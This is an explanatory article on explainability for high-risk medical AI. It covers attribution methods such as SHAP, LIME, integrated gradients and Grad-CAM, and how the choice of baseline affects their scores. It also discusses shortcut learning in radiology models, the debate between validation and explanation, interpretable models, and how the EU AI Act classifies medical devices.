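# Explainability rules for high-risk healthcare AI and how explanations can be measured

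## What is an explanation of a medical AI system, and what does an attribution method compute?

An explanation of a medical AI system is an understandable account of how the system reached its output. The output is usually a number, such as the probability that a chest radiograph shows a collapsed lung or that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Regulators and medical societies increasingly ask manufacturers to explain these numbers to the doctors who act on them. One common response is an attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to one output. When the input is an image, the scores appear as a colour overlay called a heatmap or saliency map.

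A patient record reaches a model as a row of numbers: age, heart rate, blood results, and yes-or-no entries coded as 1 or 0. An image arrives as a grid of brightness values. Many image models are convolutional neural networks, in which the first layer slides small filters across the grid. Each filter responds to a simple pattern such as an edge, and its responses across the whole image form a feature map. Later layers apply further filters to those maps, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer multiplies the final responses by weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. During training, an algorithm sets the filters and weights by comparing the network's outputs with the known diagnoses of past patients and repeatedly making small adjustments to reduce the error.

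A manufacturer could list every weight of the finished network and still be unable to say why one patient scored 0.60. The network may have millions of weights in more than a hundred layers, and a single weight rarely represents anything a doctor would name, such as fluid in the lung. The effect of one pixel also depends on the values of many others. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) write in *Grad-CAM* that such networks are hard to interpret because they do not break down into intuitive components.

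Some models are interpretable in the sense that they are simple enough for their own rules or weights to serve as the explanation. A logistic regression adds up weighted findings, and a small decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) likens these models to the scoring systems that clinicians already use. But as *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out, no user can take in a linear model in which hundreds of features matter.

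When people cannot interpret a model directly, developers compute a post-hoc explanation, which is a simpler description of the model's behaviour. A separate procedure produces it after training without changing the model. Post-hoc explanations need to be tested because they can describe the model incorrectly. An interpretable model does not have this problem because it serves as its own explanation.

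### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations for software that analyses tissue slides, notes that the literature uses all three words inconsistently. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the result means to the user. Padmanabhan and colleagues use the words almost the other way round, with interpretability covering how a model works overall and explainability covering the rationale for an individual prediction.

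In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator agreed on definitions of explainability and transparency for medical devices. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines "logic" as information about how a device reached a result, and explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an account of that logic. It defines transparency more broadly, as the degree to which the maker clearly communicates appropriate information about the device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic.

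A manufacturer can publish the make-up of the training data, the error rates, the known failure modes and the patient groups that were poorly represented without explaining why Mrs Jones scored 0.60. Another can show a heatmap with every scan without disclosing that the software misses a third of small tumours. A doctor deciding whether to use a device mostly needs information about its data, performance and limits. An explanation of one output is relevant to the narrower decision of whether to rely on the device for a particular patient.

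Attributions are only one form such an explanation can take. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework by FDA scientists (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), lists three others for medical images: prototypes, which are examples of similar inputs; counterfactuals, which show an altered case that would belong to a different class; and confidence ratings, which estimate how likely an output is to be correct.

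### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. In a model, the members are the input features and the earnings are the change in the prediction. The calculation starts from a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", then adds the patient's features one at a time and records how much the prediction changes at each step. A feature's effect can depend on which others are already present, so the calculation averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

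Suppose a model predicts the risk of sepsis from two findings, fast breathing and raised lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen. The predicted risk is 0.10 with neither finding, 0.30 with raised lactate alone, 0.20 with fast breathing alone, and 0.60 with both. For a patient with both, adding lactate first raises the risk by 0.20, and adding breathing then raises it by 0.30. Adding breathing first raises the risk by 0.10, and adding lactate then raises it by 0.40. Each finding's attribution is its average increase over the two orders, which is (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30 for lactate and (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20 for breathing. The two attributions sum to 0.50, the total rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

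With more features the same average takes this form, where $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are present and $n$ is the number of features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

In this example, the two findings raise the risk by 0.20 and 0.10 separately, but by 0.50 together. The extra 0.20 comes from their combination, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them, giving scores of 0.30 and 0.20. A doctor who sees only these scores cannot tell that there was a joint effect.

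*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. It proved that, among explanations that consist of a starting value plus one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The starting value and the scores must add up to the model's actual output. A missing feature must score zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, that feature's score must not fall. The theorem determines how to divide the change in a prediction among the features, but somebody must first decide what the model would output with a feature missing.

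Most models cannot run with a blank field, so SHAP averages the model's predictions over possible values of the missing features. When no feature is known, it starts from the average prediction over a reference group of patients. When lactate is known, it should use the average prediction over patients with that lactate level. These conditional averages are hard to estimate, and by default SHAP software instead keeps the known values and fills in the rest from other patients, as if the features were statistically independent (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026).

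The two versions can disagree about which features matter. If the record also lists the patient's ward but the model ignores it, the shortcut gives the ward a score of zero. The conditional version gives it a nonzero score, because patients in intensive care tend to have raised lactate, so learning the ward shifts the expected prediction. The shortcut's score is truer to the model, but computing it involves running the model on patients who may not exist, such as one with the lactate of someone in severe shock and the blood pressure of someone in good health. SHAP accounts for joint effects by averaging over orders, so Padmanabhan and colleagues go too far when they list as a limitation that it assumes features contribute independently to the prediction. The questionable assumption is in how the software fills in values for the features that are left out.

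For a linear model under the independence assumption, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times its distance from the average, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. A patient of average age therefore gets a score of zero for age, however large the weight on age. For other models, the computation grows quickly with the number of features. Eleven features have 2,048 combinations and thirty have more than a billion, so software samples the combinations or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

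In a worked example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, a model estimates the probability of heart disease from 11 findings, using records of 1,189 people. For one patient, the type of chest pain lowered the predicted probability by 0.15, and the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram raised it by 0.14. All the scores added up to −0.19, meaning that the patient's predicted probability was 0.19 below the average prediction. The scores describe associations that the model learned, not causes of the disease.

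### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to approximate a model near one case with a simpler model that people can read. LIME needs no access to the inside of the original model. The software makes many altered copies of the case, each with some features removed, and records the original model's output for every copy. It then fits a linear model with a small number of features to these results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original case, and presents the coefficients as the explanation. In their illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

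For images, the features are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and removing one means painting it grey. Explanations based on the presence or absence of patches cannot describe a model's reaction to a property of the whole image, such as the tint of a photograph (an example from Ribeiro and colleagues) or, by the same reasoning, the exposure of a radiograph.

LIME also assumes that a straight-line approximation is good enough near the case, and it requires a choice of what counts as near. For the sepsis patient, suppose we query the model on all four combinations of findings and halve a copy's weight for each finding removed. The best linear fit then gives lactate 0.33 and breathing 0.23, and predicts a risk of 0.58 where the model gave 0.60. LIME's original weighting is a matter of judgement, and another weighting would yield other scores. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular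 weighting makes the fit reproduce the Shapley values, here 0.30 and 0.20, and named the resulting method Kernel SHAP. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly curved model may have no faithful linear explanation even close to the case, though the software can measure how badly the line fits and report it to the user.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training a network already requires such gradients, so they are quick to compute. They were among the earliest sources of heatmaps.

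However, a gradient is the slope at a single point, and a network's output often levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though that input is the only reason the output is 1. The gradient would likewise be zero for a lactate level so high that the predicted risk has stopped rising.

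Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects slopes along the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the patient's input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. To approximate the integral, the software blends the input with the baseline in steps, say 5% input and 95% baseline, then 10% and 90%, and so on. It computes the gradient at every blend, averages the gradients for each pixel, and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's actual value and its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends usually bring the approximation to within 5%. The attributions should sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property called completeness.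 A user can check that sum and add more blends if it is off.

The sepsis model can show how plain gradients, which are slopes at a single point, differ from integrated gradients, which sum slopes along a path. If each finding can vary smoothly from 0 to 1, the formula 0.10 + 0.20*L* + 0.10*B* + 0.20*LB* reproduces all four risk predictions, where *L* is lactate and *B* is breathing. For the patient with both findings, the plain gradients are 0.40 for lactate and 0.30 for breathing. They add up to 0.70, which is more than the 0.50 rise in risk. Integrated gradients give 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to 0.50.

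These happen to equal the Shapley values, but the two methods can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first input is the smaller one all along the straight line between these points, so integrated gradients assign it the entire output of 1. The Shapley rule assigns one half to each input. Both answers are complete and follow from reasonable axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". A device maker who reports "the contribution" of a finding has therefore chosen one of several defensible definitions of contribution.

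In an early medical use, Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, using a black image as the baseline. In the photograph they show, the scores cluster on a few visible lesions and are positive around the edges and negative inside. This single example cannot establish how the network works on other photographs.

### Class activation maps

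Class activation maps start from the network's feature maps instead of the image's pixels. The original version, CAM, works only for networks that average each feature map from the last convolutional layer into one number and compute the class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Multiplying each map by its weight and adding the maps together gives an exact breakdown of the class score by image location. Networks of other designs would need rebuilding and retraining, which raised the error rate by about three percentage points in the comparison that Selvaraju and colleagues report.

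Their method, Grad-CAM, avoids the rebuilding by using gradients to find the weights. The software computes how the score for the chosen class, say pneumonia, would change with each value in a feature map $A^k$, and averages those gradients over the map to get one weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets every negative total to zero:

$$L_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

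Finally it enlarges the result to the size of the image and lays it on top.

Grad-CAM needs no baseline image, but it weights each feature map by a single average gradient. This treats everything after the last convolutional layer as roughly linear, so the exact breakdown that CAM provides is generally lost. Grad-CAM also sets negative totals to zero, which hides the places that counted against the diagnosis. The resulting heatmap is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used. On a chest radiograph 35 centimetres wide, each cell would span 2.5 centimetres, which is more than the width of many early lung tumours. Smoothly enlarging the heatmap conceals this. Later variants calculate the weights differently. Ablation-CAM, for instance, removes parts of the model in turn and measures how the prediction changes.

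### The choice of baseline

SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all compare the patient with a reference in which findings are "absent" in some sense, and the choice of reference can change the attributions as much as the choice of method can. In every row below, the sepsis patient has the same two findings and the same predicted risk of 0.60, and only the reference changes.

| Baseline | Risk at baseline | Score for lactate | Score for breathing | Sum |
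|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Fast breathing only | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Raised lactate only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average of a group, half with neither finding and half with fast breathing | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Every row is a correct Shapley calculation. The patient's breathing accounts for two fifths of the extra risk when the baseline is a healthy visitor, but none of the extra risk when the baseline is patients on a respiratory ward who all breathe fast. A score is therefore incomplete without its baseline.

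Integrated gradients usually uses an input of zeros as its baseline, which for an image is solid black. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero, and black seemed to meet both conditions for photographs of everyday objects. In medical data, however, zero often has a meaning. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. With a zero baseline, the method would assign blood sugar no importance because the difference $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. For the same reason, a black baseline gives black pixels no importance.

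Developers have tried using blurred copies of the image or random noise as the baseline, and averaging over many baselines drawn from the training data, an approach called expected gradients. Each choice represents absence differently. A blurred baseline, for example, favours fine detail because blurring changes smooth regions very little. Pathology software often divides a slide into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, but a list of zeros does not correspond to blank tissue. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) instead compares tumour slides with patches from slides that contain no tumour.

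Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of baseline matters in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They studied diseases in which something normal is missing. In some disorders of the gullet, a pressure recording lacks the normal wave of contraction. Low pressure is close to the zero baseline, so the method gives little attribution to the region that shows the disease. Their alternative is a counterfactual baseline, in which a generative model redraws the patient's own image as it might look if the patient were healthy. They kept each classifier and the attribution formula fixed, changed the baseline, and computed what fraction of the total attribution fell outside the region marked as diseased.

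With a zero baseline, the fraction was 0.85 for gullet recordings, 0.92 for chest radiographs and 0.65 for brain scans. The best counterfactual baselines lowered it to 0.72, 0.85 and 0.60, respectively. The ranking of the ordinary baselines varied between data sets. Blurring did better than zeros on chest radiographs (0.87 against 0.92) but much worse on brain scans (0.81 against 0.65), so a manufacturer cannot reuse a baseline for a different organ without checking it again.

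The improvement is in agreement with the marked regions, which does not show what the classifier used. If the healthy redrawing matches the patient's image everywhere except at the lesion, every pixel outside the lesion gets a score of zero, again because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. So if the classifier had learned to rely on a hospital's label in the corner of the film, and the redrawn image kept that label, the heatmap would leave the corner blank. The heatmap would correctly describe how the patient's image differs from a healthy version from the same hospital, but a doctor could easily take it as proof that the classifier did not use the label.

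### Four properties to test

An attribution method can thus satisfy its axioms and still mislead, and the screen does not show the choices behind it. Lago and colleagues propose judging explanations by four properties, which need separate tests because an explanation can have one without the others. Fidelity, which many authors call faithfulness, is how well the explanation reflects what the model actually used. Stability, which Lago and colleagues call consistency, is how little the explanation changes when the input or settings change, or the model is retrained, in ways that should not matter. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with expert annotation or medical knowledge. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps its intended users make better decisions or work faster.

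## Why is healthcare pressed to demand explanations that can be measured?

Doctors, developers and regulators want explanations of medical AI for different reasons. A doctor may want to catch a wrong output, justify a decision, or tell a patient why the software recommends a treatment. A developer may want to check whether a model relies on the wrong evidence. A regulator expects manufacturers to support claims about a device with measurements, and that includes any explanation the device displays. A heatmap that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

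### Catching a single wrong output

A model's accuracy describes a group of patients. If software misreads 50 of every 1,000 scans, a doctor looking at one scan knows that the output has a 5% chance of being wrong, but not whether this is one of the 50. Julia Amann, Alessandro Blasimme and colleagues (2020) emphasise this problem in *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a widely cited defence of explainability. They argue that even a well-validated system makes errors, and that when the doctor and the software disagree, an explanation can help determine which is wrong.

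Explanations help doctors catch errors only if explanations of wrong outputs look different from explanations of right ones. Suppose that doctors who see heatmaps reject 40 of 50 wrong outputs and 95 of 950 right ones. The heatmaps have then helped them catch most of the errors, though they also take some needless second looks. If the doctors instead reject 5 of the 50 and 95 of the 950, they are rejecting a tenth of each group, and the heatmaps have not helped them tell wrong outputs from right ones. That could easily happen, because one would expect a bright patch over the lung both when the software has found pneumonia and when it has mistaken a harmless shadow for pneumonia.

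### The doctor's responsibility and the patient's consent

A doctor who follows software's advice usually remains answerable for the treatment, though the law varies by country. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) reports Cornelius Ewuoso's argument that people can fully account for a decision only if they control it and are aware of its consequences. A model that nobody can interpret makes both conditions hard to meet.

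Doctors already take responsibility for acting on blood tests without being able to describe the analyser's chemistry. They rely on the laboratory's quality checks and known error rates. An explanation could make a doctor's position worse. An inaccurate heatmap gives the doctor a false reason to write in the patient's notes, and it may allow the manufacturer to argue that the doctor had everything needed to spot the mistake. Bagave and colleagues treat explainability as one tool among several and propose joint accountability so that no one party becomes the scapegoat.

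Informed consent is a weaker argument for attributions than it first seems. Amann and colleagues argue that patients cannot participate properly in decisions if their doctors cannot explain a recommendation. Yet patients consent to general anaesthesia every day, although scientists do not fully understand how it works. Most patients mainly need to know that software influenced the advice, how often it is wrong for people like them, and whether a doctor checked it.

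Scores for individual features can also mislead patients, because they describe associations, not causes. Someone who reads that smoking added 0.08 to their predicted risk of a stroke may wrongly conclude that quitting would lower their risk by 0.08.

### Models that rely on shortcuts

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical markings on skin photographs and chest drains on radiographs among known examples. Doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on drains will do well on past images but miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been treated.

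One of the oldest cases dates from the mid-1990s, when researchers at several American institutions used patient records to compare ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.) But a rule-learning program that the researchers were testing on the same problem produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

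Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned this pattern and feared that they had learned others that nobody could see, so they chose logistic regression instead.

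The researchers found the problem in a readable model and inferred that the networks shared it, without using any attribution method. Testing the networks on patients from other hospitals might not have revealed it, because the predictions would have been correct if those hospitals also treated asthma aggressively.

Image models later showed a similar weakness. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in about 1% of the others. A neural network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Ranking those images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia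 with an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test images. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. To test this directly, Zech and colleagues assembled training groups of 20,000 patients. In every group 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

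| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 5%, NIH 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai 1%, NIH 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network scored better on images from the hospitals it was trained on. Its results on images from Indiana did not improve and probably got worse, though those figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

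Heatmaps helped only partly. They highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network that relied on a cue spread across most of the image could produce a heatmap centred on the lungs, which would look normal to a radiologist.

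DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, went further and tested what their heatmaps showed. Many early COVID-19 detectors had learned from one collection of images of infected patients and a separate collection of everyone else, so any difference between the collections, medical or not, predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues recreated this set-up with 408 COVID-19 radiographs from publications and websites and 112,120 radiographs from the NIH. They also built a second data set from two collections in the same region of Spain. Networks trained on either data set had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 and 0.70 when tested on the other data set.

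DeGrave and colleagues computed the heatmaps with expected gradients. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, the corners of the image and the shoulders. To test whether the markers affected the network's output, the researchers swapped them between an image of a COVID-19 patient and an image of someone without the disease. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the uninfected person jumped from about one in a million to about one half. For the infected patient it fell only slightly, from above 99.99% to about 99%. The researchers then repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. No patch lowered the infected patient's probability by as much as the marker had, and only four raised the uninfected person's probability by more.

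Testing at new hospitals would not have caught every shortcut. Infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in both data sets, so a network could rely on position and keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital. These detectors probably harmed few people. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his computer science department, that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent". Better data can also remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public data set, but not in three others curated by medical professionals.

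Shortcuts remain a problem in newer systems. A 2026 study by Muhammad Dawood and colleagues examined models that predict a tumour's molecular features from microscope images. It covered more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer, according to ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology*. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* reports that such models may rely on other disease features that often accompany the one they are meant to detect. In bowel cancer, for example, BRAF gene mutations often occur together with a DNA repair defect that changes how the tissue looks. A model could infer the mutation from the defect and be wrong about patients who have only one of the two.

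A model also doesn't necessarily use every cue available to it, so evidence is needed to show whether it takes a shortcut. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) notes that networks can detect race in medical images without necessarily using it for a diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that removed information about the hospital from the features of UNI, a large pathology model. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for recognising disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the diagnosis did not depend on the hospital.

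### Does validation make explanation unnecessary?

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never insisted on knowing why something works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works. Evidence that these treatments work justifies their use. A good theory does not guarantee a good treatment. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they reasonably believed these heartbeats led to sudden death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths. London concludes that regulators should demand rigorous proof that a system works for a specific task, and that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand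 it may harm patients.

The comparison with aspirin is a good one, but a model's test results are less likely to hold in a new hospital. Aspirin has the same contents everywhere, while a new hospital's radiographs may come from a different scanner and carry different markers. The asthma case raises a further difficulty, because acting on the prediction would have been dangerous even though it was accurate. London could fairly answer that this calls for better validation, such as a trial that tracks patient outcomes. But such a trial would have exposed the problem by letting people with asthma come to harm, and reading the rule exposed it without putting anyone at risk.

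Amann and colleagues agree with London that a system needs clinical validation, but they do not think validation is enough, because it gives the doctor no way to deal with the errors that remain.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam doubt that present methods can provide those means. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), they discuss a heatmap that highlights part of the chest in a suspected case of pneumonia. The model might have responded to a cloudy patch in the lung, the outline of the heart, or a texture from the scanner. The heatmap does not show which, and doctors are likely to assume that the model used whatever they would have used themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead of explanations for individual patients, though they still see a use for explanations when developers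 audit a model as a whole.

DeGrave and colleagues drew almost the opposite lesson from their COVID-19 work, and called explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. But their evidence came from an audit in which they could run experiments on thousands of images, while a doctor has one patient and a few minutes. Joseph Janizek, a co-author, told the Allen School that a model might appear to behave well on a handful of radiographs and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images". This supports using heatmaps to investigate a model before its release much more than showing them at the bedside.

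The defenders have since narrowed their claim. In *To Explain or Not to Explain?* (2022), Amann and another group of colleagues examined software that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. They concluded that the value of an explanation depends on the setting, the users, how well developers have validated the software and what role it plays in the decision. A dispatcher with seconds to act may have no use for an explanation that would help a specialist plan treatment.

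In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, published in *Science*, Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues (2021) object to post-hoc explanations in general. They point out that the black box still makes the prediction, while a second, simpler function supplies a rationale afterwards. This gives users a false sense of understanding. Similar patients may receive different explanations, and an approximate explanation does little to make anyone accountable for the decision. The researchers want regulators to focus on whether a device is safe and effective when used by the people it is intended for.

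Their description fits LIME better than it fits Shapley values or integrated gradients, which divide up the original model's output. But the scores from those two methods change with the baseline, so the worry about false understanding still applies. Amann and colleagues had already accepted that explanations of neural networks are approximations, but still held that leaving explainability out of clinical decision support would threaten core ethical values in medicine.

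### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, shares these doubts about post-hoc explanations but wants developers to replace black-box models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. In one of her examples, the heatmap showing why a photograph of a husky might be classified as "husky" is nearly the same as the one showing why it might be classified as "flute".

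Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age and blood pressure. Caruana and colleagues provide some of the best medical evidence for this. They returned to one of the old pneumonia data sets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model of this form:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

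Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, and $g$ converts it to a scale on which contributions add up. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how the risk changes with one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ shows the joint effect of two features. A doctor can look at every curve. On 4,352 test patients, the model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two hard-to-read models. On a much larger set of hospital readmissions, its AUC was 0.783, almost the same as the 0.784 of the best hard-to-read model.

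The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time an expert could delete the term or redraw the curve. Other curves suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk, perhaps because those patients received care sooner. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the rule-learning program of the 1990s had not revealed the pattern for chest pain or a similar one for heart disease. The heart rate curve revealed a quirk in the records, where about 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero because it was normal or nobody had measured it.

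Someone still has to read an interpretable model critically. This one had 56 terms, and a reviewer who knew nothing about how hospitals treat asthma might have deleted the curve as noise or left it alone. Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar. Amann and colleagues point to the same trade-off between performance and built-in explainability. Rudin's argument is persuasive where an interpretable model performs as well, but for many imaging devices, manufacturers will keep using neural networks and adding explanations afterwards.

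### From explainable to measurably explainable

Device regulators normally settle arguments like these by asking for evidence. A manufacturer that says its software measures a tumour to within two millimetres has to produce the measurements. A manufacturer that supplies a heatmap is also making a factual claim, that the bright regions contributed most to the output. If nobody has tested that claim, the clinician sees an unvalidated heatmap next to a validated output.

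Lago and colleagues write that manufacturers increasingly want to include explanations in their devices, but that there is still no consensus on what makes an explanation good. They also cite an experiment in which readers of medical images did worse when researchers deliberately gave them incorrect computer marks. An explanation can therefore do harm even when the diagnosis it accompanies comes from a carefully tested model.

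The marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues shows what such evidence might look like. The heatmaps suggested that the network used the markers. Moving a marker changed the output, and the random patches gave a baseline for how much change to expect by chance. If the marker had made no more difference than a random patch, the heatmap would have failed the test. One pair of images is far too little to validate a method, but a manufacturer could run the same comparison on thousands of pairs.

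Sceptics have as much reason to want these tests as supporters do. London demands validation before use, which applies to a heatmap as well as to a diagnosis. Ghassemi and colleagues complain that current methods are unreliable, and only testing can confirm or refute that for a given device.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* argues that explanations should follow the way clinicians already reason. Radiologists assessing the prostate, for example, rely on different types of MRI image for different zones of the gland. But a manufacturer could meet the demand for familiar reasoning with heatmaps that look right to radiologists even though the network relies on something else. Such heatmaps would be just as convincing when the diagnosis was wrong, so a regulator that checked only whether they matched radiologists' reasoning could approve explanations that hide the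 errors they are supposed to reveal.

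## What does European law require?

European Union law requires the makers of most AI medical devices to help hospitals and doctors interpret a device's output, but it sets no test of whether that help is accurate. The duties come mainly from the AI Act of 2024, which covers AI in every sector and applies directly in all member states. Its strictest requirements are for high-risk AI systems and will start to apply to medical devices on 2 August 2028, unless a planned revision of the device rules removes them first.

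### How a medical device becomes high-risk

Article 6(1) of the AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU law listed in Annex I. These laws include the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood and tissue. Second, the product must require assessment by an outside organisation before it goes on sale. For medical devices, that organisation is a notified body.

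The MDR sorts devices into classes by risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa or higher, where a notified body must assess every device. A program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis therefore meets both conditions of Article 6(1). The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI medical devices are high-risk, and that only a narrow group may fall outside this category, such as some class I devices that manufacturers certify themselves. Models that a hospital builds for its own patients may also fall outside Article 6(1), because the MDR allows some in-house devices without a notified body.

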